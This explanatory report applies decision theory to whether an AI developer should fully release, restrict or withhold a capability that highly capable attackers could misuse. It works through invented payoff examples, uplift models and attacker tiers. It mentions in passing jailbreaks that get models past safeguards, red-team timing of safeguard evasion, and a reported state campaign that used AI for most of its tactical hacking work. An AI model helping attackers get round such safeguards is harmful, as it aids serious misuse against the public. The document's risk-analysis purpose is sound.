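# Deciding Whether to Release an AI Capability When the Probability of Highly Capable Attackers Is Unknown

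## The decision, the attacker and the terms used

When a company builds an AI model with a capability that attackers could use to cause serious harm, the company usually decides who may use it. A regulator may also have a say, and an auditor may check the reasoning. That reasoning is often presented as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The three main options are full release, which opens the capability to everyone; vetted access, which limits it to users the developer has checked; and withholding, which keeps it from all outside users.

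The choice is hardest when releasing the capability would be well worthwhile if no highly capable attacker ever used it but ruinous if one did, and nobody can credibly estimate how likely that is. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several methods for this situation, but they can lead to different decisions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a choice of this kind in 2026. In April it gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software weaknesses, which defenders can patch and attackers can exploit. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026), the group included about 150 organisations, whose users had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by June.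 Vetted access can therefore keep much of the benefit. In June Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, and vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. The split was still in place in November, when, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version. This is vetted access for the hacking capability, even though everyone can use the rest of the model.

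Restricting access to an AI capability can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, a problem that *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they caught some harmless requests, and at launch they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. Restrictions also depend on the developer keeping control of the model, because users with a full copy can often remove the safeguards. For example, anyone could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023).

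### Ordinary misusers and highly capable attackers

Ordinary misusers are the many people, including novices, who use a model for things like fraud, phishing or crude malware. Estimating what they will do is a fairly normal statistical problem. A highly capable attacker is a rare actor with the skill, money and patience to use an AI capability to cause very large harm, and estimating what such an attacker will do is mostly not a normal statistical problem.

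Ordinary misusers leave records. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, a method for judging how likely a given malicious use is, suggest looking at the developer's own monitoring, investigations by journalists and open-source researchers, and databases of incidents. These records are skewed because people hide misuse, but there are many cases, and a developer who saw ten thousand attempts at fraud last quarter can make a sensible estimate for the next quarter. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, a founding work in the economics of uncertainty, made the same observation about trade, writing that a producer can foresee the wants of many customers more accurately than any one customer can foresee their own.

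There may be only a handful of highly capable attackers in the world, or none interested in this particular model, and any who exist have every reason to leave no trace before they act. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the model and on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions, which are hard to find out. A developer can't learn them by testing the model before release. A year without a ruinous attack is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because if the yearly chance of one were 3%, there would still be a 97% chance of a year without one.

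Yet most of the possible loss would come from these few people. A thousand frauds that each cause a loss of one unit add up to a tenth of a single loss of 10,000 units.

Safeguards also work differently on highly capable attackers. Anthropic said in June that it probably could not rule out every jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. That seems a good plan against people who need scale, but delay and expense are least likely to deter someone with money and patience. The company also cited concern about "well-resourced malicious actors" as a reason for widening its blocks on biology. Its announcement gave no probability of an attempt by such actors, and it is hard to see how the company could have made a defensible estimate.

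### Risk, deep uncertainty and the case in between

Most later writers start from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Risk means that people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. They can calculate the distribution, as with dice, or learn it from past statistics, as an insurer does with house fires without knowing whose house will burn. Uncertainty means that nobody can form such a group because the situation is unique or nearly so. Ordinary misuse is close to risk, but the first ruinous attack through a new AI capability is a case of uncertainty because there are no similar instances to group it with.

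John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people cannot always even say which of two probabilities is larger. One of its examples is the *Waratah*, a ship that vanished in South African waters. The rate for reinsuring it rose from 75 per cent to 83 and then fell to 78 as search ships left port and unidentified wreckage turned up. Keynes doubted that these rates were reasoned estimates of anything, and a market can produce a price that isn't based on a probability.

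The same doubt applies to any single figure for the chance of a highly capable attack, since an expert under enough pressure will always supply one. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though it is doubtful that anyone would act on it. The best-known line on the subject is that for some matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Sunstein dates it to 1921, but it comes from a later article, *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937). Keynes then says that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had the probabilities.

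Knight conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference to someone facing a single case, who turns their opinion into a rough probability and acts on it whether or not statistics support it. But he added that few decisions really stand alone, because a person faces many gambles in a lifetime and the errors partly cancel. He made an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or life at stake, and a release that might end in ruin looks a lot like one of these.

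People face deep uncertainty when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot defend, or cannot agree on, probabilities for them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat the phrase as a synonym for "Knightian uncertainty" and for "ambiguity". *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI, addresses a worse condition than deep uncertainty, "radical uncertainty", in which nobody can conceive of all the events that matter, so some outcomes are missing from the list and no decision rule can weigh them.

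Sunstein uses "bounded uncertainty" for the case between risk and deep uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability falls within certain bounds. He treats the whole range as a continuum. People who know that a probability is between 1.99% and 2% are practically dealing with risk, while bounds of 1% and 99% leave them knowing almost nothing. Bounds are sometimes enough to make a decision. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

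Bounds on a probability don't imply that it has an exact value between them. *A Treatise on Probability* describes how people place an unmeasurable probability between two measurable ones and then come to believe that it must have such a value. If the evidence supports only "somewhere between 0 and 5%", it doesn't follow that 2.5% is the best guess. Treating every value in that range as equally likely is another assumption about probabilities, which Sunstein calls "essentially arbitrary".

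The range is the set of attack probabilities, or attacker types, that the decision-maker takes seriously. Dominitz and Manski warn that changing this range can markedly change which option is chosen. Setting it too narrow assumes knowledge nobody has, while setting it too wide ignores available evidence.

### The running example

This example uses an invented developer, capability and set of numbers. The numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not evidence about any real model.

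Let q, the attack probability, be the yearly probability that a highly capable attacker causes the large loss through the fully released model, beyond what would have happened without it. Full release brings a benefit of 100 units a year, after subtracting the cost of ordinary misuse, and a loss of 10,000 units if the attack happens. On average it yields

100 − 10,000q.

Vetted access keeps a benefit of 40. It also keeps some of the danger, because a checked user may be an impostor or may have an account stolen. The share of the full-release risk that remains under a more restricted form of release is the exposure, s. Here s is one tenth, so vetted access yields

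40 − (0.1 × 10,000q) = 40 − 1,000q.

Withholding yields 0.

In decision theory, a state is one way the world might be that the decision-maker cannot control or observe before deciding. Here, each possible value of q is a state. A payoff is what an option yields in a given state. At q = 3%, for example, full release brings a benefit of 100 units and an average loss of 300, so its payoff is −200.

| Attack probability (q) | Full release | Vetted access | Withhold |
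|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 3% | −200 | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | −400 | −10 | 0 |

The payoffs are averages, so no actual year would end at −200. Under full release, a year ends at 100 if there is no attack and at −9,900 if there is one. If the table instead had "attack" and "no attack" as its two states, a rule based on the worst state would judge full release by the −9,900. Here the states are values of q, so the same rule uses the worst average, which is −400. Both tables are valid.

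Because of the words "beyond what would have happened without it", an attacker who would have managed just as well with a textbook, a search engine or a competitor's model adds nothing to q. Anthropic uses "uplift" in much the same sense, for help towards serious harm that malicious actors could not have got from other sources. The 0 for withholding is therefore a baseline and does not mean that the world is safe. Attacks by other routes may still happen, whichever of the three options is chosen. For the same reason, q can fall because a rival has already released something equally dangerous.

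The example makes two simplifications. It holds q fixed, which assumes that attackers do not change their plans when the developer changes the form of release. It also measures everything in one unit, though real losses include deaths and damage to public goods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites unquantifiable harms as one reason cost-benefit analysis suits this field poorly.

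### Regret and the four families of rule

Almost everyone accepts that a decision-maker should drop dominated options before applying any decision rule. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. No option is dominated in the example, because full release does best at q = 0, vetted access at 1% and 3%, and withholding at 5%. Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, only more or less reasonable ways.

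The break-even probability is the attack probability at which two options are equally good and their ranking flips. In the table, full release and withholding break even at q = 1%, where both yield 0.

The expected-loss rule chooses the option with the lowest average loss under one stated probability distribution. To use it, someone has to assign a probability to each row of the table.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, needs no such statement. The decision-maker finds each option's worst result over the range and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in a 1950 book.

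Leonard Savage, reviewing that book a year later, thought it too pessimistic to look only at worst cases and proposed comparing each option with what was achievable. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields there than the best available option. At q = 1%, full release yields 0 and vetted access yields 30, so full release has a regret of 30. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret over the range is smallest. People sometimes confuse it with the worst-case rule, but the two pick the same option only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out. The minimax regret rule is already used in AI safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures regret as the extra probability of catastrophe under a given rule, compared with the best rule a regulator could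 have picked if they had known the technology in advance.

The fourth family looks for options that still work acceptably when the estimates are wrong. Info-gap analysis takes a best estimate and a minimum requirement, and measures how far the estimate can be off before an option fails the requirement. That distance is the option's info-gap robustness. Robust decision making tests plans in many simulated futures to find the conditions under which each plan fails. Planners use it widely for climate and disaster risk, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, its suitability for advanced AI remains largely untested.

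## Checking whether the attack probability can be estimated

The expected-loss rule is the natural place to start because it settles the choice if someone can supply a good probability. In the running example, the rule needs only the average value of q, not the full distribution, because each payoff changes by a fixed amount for every extra percentage point of q. A developer who could justify an average of 2% would expect payoffs of −100 from full release, 20 from vetted access and 0 from withholding, and would choose vetted access.

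Researchers have built serious models to estimate the probability of an attack, and some of the inputs come from experiments. The models work best for ordinary misusers.

### A model for novices

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The paper's "uplift model" estimates the yearly damage from misuse when the assistant is available with its safeguards, then subtracts the damage that would have happened without the assistant.

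The calculation starts with a, the number of attempts a year, and D, the damage from one successful attempt. An attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it. Some people give up early and others persist, so experts also estimate f(t), which describes how attempts are spread over different lengths of time t. The last ingredient is p(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The risk is

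R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where the integral is the average chance of success across attempts of all lengths.

Only the success curve, p(t), differs between the scenarios. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the assistant, then use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate a second for an assistant with no safeguards. To get the curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer hires a red team to try to break the safeguards and records how long its members take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real misuser would make the same requests in the same order and be delayed by the same amount of time, so the safeguards shift the second curve to the right.

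Suppose there are two attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and a success causes 10,000 units of damage. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time without the assistant and 5% of the time with the assistant but no safeguards. If safeguards add 50 days of evasion to every 50 days of work, a misuser gets only 50 days of work done in 100, which might reduce the chance of success to 2%. The expected annual damage is then 200 units without the assistant and 400 with the safeguarded assistant, so the uplift is 200 units, or 0.02 extra successes, a year. If the people involved were highly capable attackers, this would correspond to a q of about 2%.

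The paper's printed formula for the risk without the assistant seems to contain a slip. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, although the paper defines a separate no-assistant curve. This can't be intended, because safeguards only slow people down, so the safeguarded assistant can never be riskier than the unprotected one and the uplift could never be positive. In the example above, the uplift would be 400 − 1,000 = −600, as if releasing the assistant prevented harm. Using the no-assistant curve instead gives a sensible answer.

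This is a good way to estimate risk from novices. People can dispute each input separately, and a developer can keep the red team working after release and update the estimate. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone discovers a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

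However, the model covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case therefore also has to claim that the assistant can't add serious risk in any other way. The evidence for this claim, and so the basis for leaving highly capable attackers out of the calculation, is experts' assessment of the capability tests.

Adding them back would be difficult. The red team's members are more skilled than novices, so their results give a cautious estimate of what novices could do, but a developer would struggle to hire a team that is reliably better than a state intelligence service. The risk model also treats attempts as independent and spread evenly over the year, which doesn't describe one patient group waiting for the right moment. No one would know what value to use for a either, since the number of such groups interested in the AI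 model could easily be zero or one.

### Adding more capable attackers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do include highly capable attackers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They sort attackers into five tiers, from AT1, who are low-skilled and numerous, to AT5, who operate at the level of a nation state. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divide it among ten types of attack. They then calculate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year if the public could use it through the developer's servers.

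| Attacker tier | Added harm a year with public access | Share of that harm left under vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | $26.40 billion | 0.1% |
| AT2 | $23.25 billion | 0.5% |
| AT3 | $18.00 billion | 0.9% |
| AT4 | $0.24 billion | 4.5% |
| AT5 | $0.01 billion | 9% |

The paper's tiny figures for AT4 and AT5 were chosen by its authors, so they offer little reassurance. For AT3, the paper uses a success rate of 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten experimental runs. That rate is uncertain too, because multiplying together the paper's estimates for the separate phases of an attack gives 8.4%, and the paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question.

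For the top two tiers, AT4 and AT5, they assumed that a model at this level would give little help to state-level operations, which need rare access to targets, long periods of stealth and a strategic motive. They attributed the extra attempts in these tiers to less skilled newcomers and gave those attempts success rates of between 0.1% and 1%, compared with 10% to 20% for existing attempts. If the extra attempts succeeded as often as the existing ones, the added harm from these tiers would be about $3.6 billion instead of $0.25 billion. The overall total would rise by only 5%, but the part from the most capable attackers would be nearly fifteen times as large.

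A reported espionage campaign gives some reason to doubt the low figures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work. This doesn't show how much more the group achieved than it would have without AI, but a capable group presumably wouldn't hand over that much of its work for no gain. Despite the uncertainty, Jackson and colleagues want developers to set numerical risk limits so that they can tell when they are approaching one. They propose using Bayesian networks, which link many separate probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Their worked example is phishing, for which there is plenty of evidence.

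Rough numbers can still support a conclusion. Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion a year, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. The added harm from public access exceeds that limit even at the bottom of the interval for cybercrime costs, where it is $13.6 billion. The central total of $67.9 billion leaves out the model's benefit to defenders, but even if that benefit cancelled all the harm from AT1 and AT2, about $18 billion would remain. The added harm from vetted access is $0.32 billion, which is below the limit, but this result is weaker because it depends on the exposure figures in the last column of the table, which are the authors' own unsourced assumptions. They put exposure highest for AT5, at 9%, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. That is close to the one tenth in the running example.

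The paper applies the same formula to biological attacks but deliberately gives no number. Crime reports, breach records and simulated attacks can help correct a wrong estimate about cybercrime. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how likely an attacker is to complete every stage, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses, but they have no outcomes to check them against.

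Capability tests only partly fill this gap, because most measure knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests for the later practical stages. Anthropic's trials found that people scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols with one model's help and 1.97 times as high with its successor's, while the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise.

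### What the attacker knows

A lack of data may not be the only problem. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticises a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used for terrorism, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. Anterola and colleagues use much the same formula. Brown and Cox object that attackers act on what they themselves know, which may differ from what the analyst knows.

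In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or protect partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Under a standard analysis, the attacker will choose B because it has better odds, so the defender should protect only against B.

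But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. The attacker then goes ahead with B if it would work (a 60% chance) and switches to A if it wouldn't (40%). Defending only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. The defender had the right success rates but wrongly assumed that the attacker would learn nothing more before choosing. If the attacker could research both plans, the probabilities of attack would change again, to 30% for A and 42% for B. A defender who doesn't know what research is possible can't tell which of these probabilities to use.

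Past data can mislead in a similar way when it mixes elite and ordinary attackers. Brown and Cox give these invented figures for successful attacks.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for both groups. A has the higher overall rate only because elite attackers have mostly used A so far. A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushes attackers towards B, a larger share of attacks will succeed. An AI developer who pools all its records of misuse could make the same mistake.

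Estimates can also change the behaviour they predict. An attacker who learns which attacks the defender considers most likely may avoid them, which makes the estimate wrong. An attacker who is unsure what will work may instead choose the attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, and so confirm the estimate. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders should often stop looking for a single correct probability and plan for a set of possible ones.

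Brown and Cox's examples don't quite show that good probability estimates are impossible. In the two-plan case, the defender does better by replacing a bad estimate of the attacker's choice (100% for B) with a good one (60% for B and 40% for A). They also accept that analysts can sometimes model what an attacker may learn.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua try to estimate the probability of an attack by modeling the attacker's decision. The defender first uses probability distributions to describe what the attacker might want and believe, since both are uncertain. A computer then draws one set of wants and beliefs from these distributions, finds the best action for an attacker who holds them, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which attacking is the best action is the estimated attack probability.

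In their example, a government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces one class of terrorist and a 20% chance that it faces another. In 10,000 runs for each class, the first tries a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39%, so the combined probability is 75%. On the government's scale of outcomes, using marshals then scores 74.0 and not using them 45.9.

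The method makes it easier to use intelligence about an attacker's aims, but it still depends on guesses about people who hide what they want. It also has no clear stopping point, because the attacker's choice depends on what they expect the defender to do, which depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the information runs out. They then insert a "noninformative" distribution, meant to favour no particular answer, and check whether the recommendation depends on it. If it does, the defender needs more information. For a highly capable attacker whom nobody has identified, the information may run out at the first step.

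More reassuringly, the figures in the marshals example imply that marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%, though the authors don't discuss this. The government therefore only has to defend the claim that the probability is above 31%, which is much weaker than the claim that it is 75%.

### Expert estimates of a biological attack

Developers who have neither records nor a usable model of the attacker may ask experts. Biological weapons are the most studied case. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) noted that analysing the security risks of biological research requires first judging how likely an attack is, and called such assessments "fraught with uncertainty".

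For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

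*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combined historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by one person acting alone. Righetti concluded that the yearly probability might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks with them. That would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

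Only the increases are relevant to q, which includes only the risk that the model adds. They are 1.2 percentage points in the institute's study and 0.85 in Righetti's. The two are surprisingly close for such a hard question, though they concern different events and different assumptions about AI. A median also doesn't show how much the individual estimates differed.

Forecasters can come to disagree less without their estimates becoming more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, followed a randomised trial of how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak, and the range of estimates narrowed notably. They may have been partly learning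 from the trial and partly moving towards the group.

Superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records, predicted the trial's outcome better than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. Nobody can yet check the forecasts of an epidemic against an outcome. The forecasters also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement in skills, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. So estimating an attack probability takes further judgement, even with a good laboratory measurement.

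### Testing an estimate before using it

A developer who receives an estimate of q can ask three things about it.

- **Is there a reference class?** This is a group of similar past cases from which to learn a rate, as there is for phishing.
- **Do the experts agree closely enough to settle the choice?** Estimates that differ tenfold do no harm if they all favour the same option. Estimates that differ by a fifth can be a serious problem if they favour different ones.
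- **Does the probability depend on the choice?** Attackers may change their plans once they see how the developer has released the model, or once they read the developer's estimate. The developer then needs a separate probability for each option.

The developer can use the expected-loss rule with some confidence if there is a reference class, the experts agree closely enough, and attackers won't react to the decision. Many estimates about ordinary misuse would meet all three conditions. An estimate of q for a highly capable attacker has no reference class, and these attackers are the most likely to adapt. The experts may still agree closely enough, because how much agreement is enough depends partly on how precise the estimate must be for the decision.

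### Break-even analysis

A developer can use break-even analysis to find out how precise the estimate of q needs to be. To compare two options, the developer sets their payoffs equal and solves for q, which gives the value at which the decision would change.

- **Full release and withholding:** 100 − 10,000q = 0, so q = 1%.
- **Full release and vetted access:** 100 − 10,000q = 40 − 1,000q, so 9,000q = 60 and q is about 0.67%.
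- **Vetted access and withholding:** 40 − 1,000q = 0, so q = 4%.

| Attack probability (q) | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67% | Full release |
| Between 0.67% and 4% | Vetted access |
| Above 4% | Withholding |

The 1% figure doesn't appear in this table because vetted access is better than both other options at that point. The figure matters only if vetted access is unavailable, perhaps because the developer can't check users.

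The two biological estimates show why this is useful, although the example's payoffs are invented and not meant to fit a real pathogen. Full release would be better than withholding if q were 0.85%, as Righetti estimates, but worse if q were 1.2%, as the institute estimates. A developer with only those two options would have to decide which estimate to believe. If vetted access is also available, it is the best option under both estimates, and it would still be the best if the true probability were three times the higher estimate.

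If the whole credible range of q lies within one row of the table, the developer can choose that row's option without any further method. A range of 1% to 3% means vetted access, and a range of 0 to 0.5% means full release. The choice is the same however the probabilities are spread within the range.

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when uncertainty is bounded in this way, as with the cybersecurity regulation whose lowest benefit exceeds its cost. The method fails when the bounds are too wide, for example when costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion.

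In the running example, a range of 0 to 5% is too wide to settle the choice, because each of the three options is best somewhere in it. The expected-loss rule doesn't settle it either, because its result depends on how likely each value in the range is. Someone who treats every value as equally likely gets an average of 2.5% and chooses vetted access. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that q is 0 and a 10% chance that it is 5% gets an average of 0.5% and chooses full release. Both views fit the range, and there may be no evidence to choose between them.

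The break-even points depend on the other numbers in the calculation. If the loss were 20,000 units instead of 10,000, all three would halve, and vetted access would be best between 0.33% and 2%. Exposure matters even more, because vetted access is worth considering only if it keeps out enough of the danger. In this example, once exposure reaches 40%, vetted access is no longer the best option at any value of q. At 50%, it would beat full release only when q was above 1.2%, and withholding only when q was below 0.8%. A developer may therefore learn more from testing its user checks than from asking another panel of experts about q.

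The same reasoning shows when more research on q is worthwhile. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change the decision. If the range is 1% to 3%, narrowing it to 1.5% to 2% wouldn't change the developer's choice of vetted access. If the range is 0 to 5%, research that ruled out everything below 0.67% would rule out full release, which could be very valuable. Waiting for such research also causes losses, as Sunstein notes, and the missing information makes those losses hard to calculate too. In the running example, a developer who withholds the model while waiting gives up 100 units a year if there turns out to be no attacker.

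## Setting the range of attackers and applying the worst-case rule

In the running example, each of the three options is best somewhere between 0 and 5%. A developer who can't narrow that range can still use the worst-case rule, but the answer depends heavily on which attackers the range includes.

### Three ways to state a range

The simplest range is an interval for q, such as 0 to 3%. The arithmetic is easy because the payoffs of full release and vetted access fall steadily as q rises, so the worst result for each is always at the upper end. But a reviewer can't tell from the interval alone which attackers the developer had in mind, or what would have to be true for q to reach 4%.

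A list of attacker types gives the reviewer more to check. Each entry describes the most capable attacker who might be interested in the model and gives the q that would follow. Here is an invented list for the running example.

| Most capable attacker interested | Budget | Skill | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 |
| Small group | $1 million | A few trained specialists | 1% |
| Large organisation | $50 million | A full specialist team | 3% |
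| State agency | Over $1 billion | Specialist teams and spies | 5% |

The developer doesn't have to say how likely each row is. The list can also show different exposures for different attackers, which a single interval for q can't show. A large organisation may find it easier than a small group to pose as a legitimate customer. If its exposure were 20% instead of 10%, vetted access at q = 3% would yield 40 − (0.2 × 300) = −20 instead of 10. At that q, vetted access is better than withholding only if exposure is below about 13%.

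A mixture starts from what the developer knows about ordinary misusers and adds an allowance for strangers. The developer assumes that a share 1 − ε of attackers come from a distribution estimated from past records, and that the remaining share, ε, come from an unknown distribution that could be anything. To get a yearly figure, treat the year's most serious attacker as one draw from this mixture. The expected loss is then a weighted average of a known part and an unknown part. At worst, every attacker in the unknown part causes the maximum loss, so

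worst expected loss = (1 − ε) × ordinary expected loss + ε × maximum loss.

Suppose full release brings 120 units before any misuse and ordinary misuse causes a loss of 20, so the benefit is 100, as in the example. If ε is 3%, the worst expected loss is (0.97 × 20) + (0.03 × 10,000) = 319.4, and the payoff is −199.4. An interval of 0 to 3% gives a worst payoff of −200. The results are almost the same because choosing ε requires the same judgement as choosing the upper end of the interval for q. The records help to estimate the loss of 20, which hardly affects the result, but not ε, which accounts for 300 of the 319.4 units.

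Other statistical methods require a judgement about a different quantity. Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, look for the distribution with the lowest expected payoff among those that are plausible enough. One of their measures of plausibility is relative entropy, which describes how far one distribution is from another. If the best estimate of q is 0.5%, a limit of 0.03 lets q rise to about 3%, and a limit of 0.07 lets it rise to about 5%. Few people could say which limit is right, so it is probably easier to argue about q directly.

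### Finding attackers that the range leaves out

A list of possible attackers can't include one nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those people have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. It proposes a routine for imagining more such events, modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from a detailed, invented attack.

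In each round, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost, and updates these estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the figures into a new estimate of the overall risk, publishes it with the story, and then starts another round. The story may also suggest a defence if it contains a point at which a different action would have prevented the loss.

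The paper gives a formula for what an analyst misses by relying on history alone. On average, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss from an imagined event by

(1 − π) × frequency × severity,

where π is the chance that the analyst would have noticed the danger anyway. For an event with a frequency of 1% a year and a loss of 10,000 units, an analyst with a 40% chance of noticing it would leave out 60 of the 100 units of expected loss.

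The writers and underwriters work separately so that the underwriters can judge frightening stories sceptically. This separation doesn't help if the underwriters are just as anxious as the writers. One inflated estimate can then push the total past the point where a regulator would ban or delay a technology, especially in the early rounds. Nobody can check the estimates against a real outcome, and people who have imagined many catastrophes may become too confident that they have thought of everything.

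For a developer worried about highly capable attackers, the stories are probably more useful than the probabilities. The underwriters have no better evidence about such attackers than anyone else, but a good story can add to the list of attacker types. Under the worst-case rule, a new type can only make an option's worst result worse or leave it unchanged. A team that keeps inventing stronger attackers will therefore eventually withhold every model, unless someone also decides which attackers are realistic enough to include.

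### Applying the rule

Wald's version of the rule compares each option's worst possible outcome. If the developer applies it to the outcome of a single year, vetted access comes last, even though it makes a successful attack ten times less likely. Such an attack leaves full release at −9,900 and vetted access at −9,960, because vetted access brought in less benefit beforehand. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) raises a related problem in pandemic policy. Every available policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome, so a rule based only on that outcome can't help to choose between them.

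The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a version in 1989 that avoids this problem, known as maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker starts with a set of probability distributions, finds each option's average result under each distribution, and judges the option by its lowest average. In symbols, the decision-maker chooses the option a that maximises

min E<sub>p</sub>[u(a)] over all p in P,

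where P is the set of distributions, u is the value of an outcome and E<sub>p</sub> is the average under distribution p. The payoffs in the running example are already averages, so the developer only has to find the lowest one for each option.

| Range for q | Full release, worst | Vetted access, worst | Withhold, worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5% | 50 | 35 | 0 | Full release |
| 0 to 3% | −200 | 10 | 0 | Vetted access |
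| 0 to 5% | −400 | −10 | 0 | Withhold |

Under the worst-case rule, the developer chooses as if certain that q equals the upper bound of the range. The choice therefore changes when that bound crosses one of the break-even probabilities, 0.67% and 4%. For example, raising the bound from 3.9% to 4.1% changes the choice from vetted access to withholding.

Probabilities between the ends of the range don't affect the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that the set of distributions is convex, so it contains every weighted mixture of its members. According to *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023), which applies the rule to financial shocks, extending the set from individual shocks to all distributions over them doesn't change the worst-case problem. The same is true here, because a mixture of q = 0 and q = 3% can't have a worse average than q = 3% alone.

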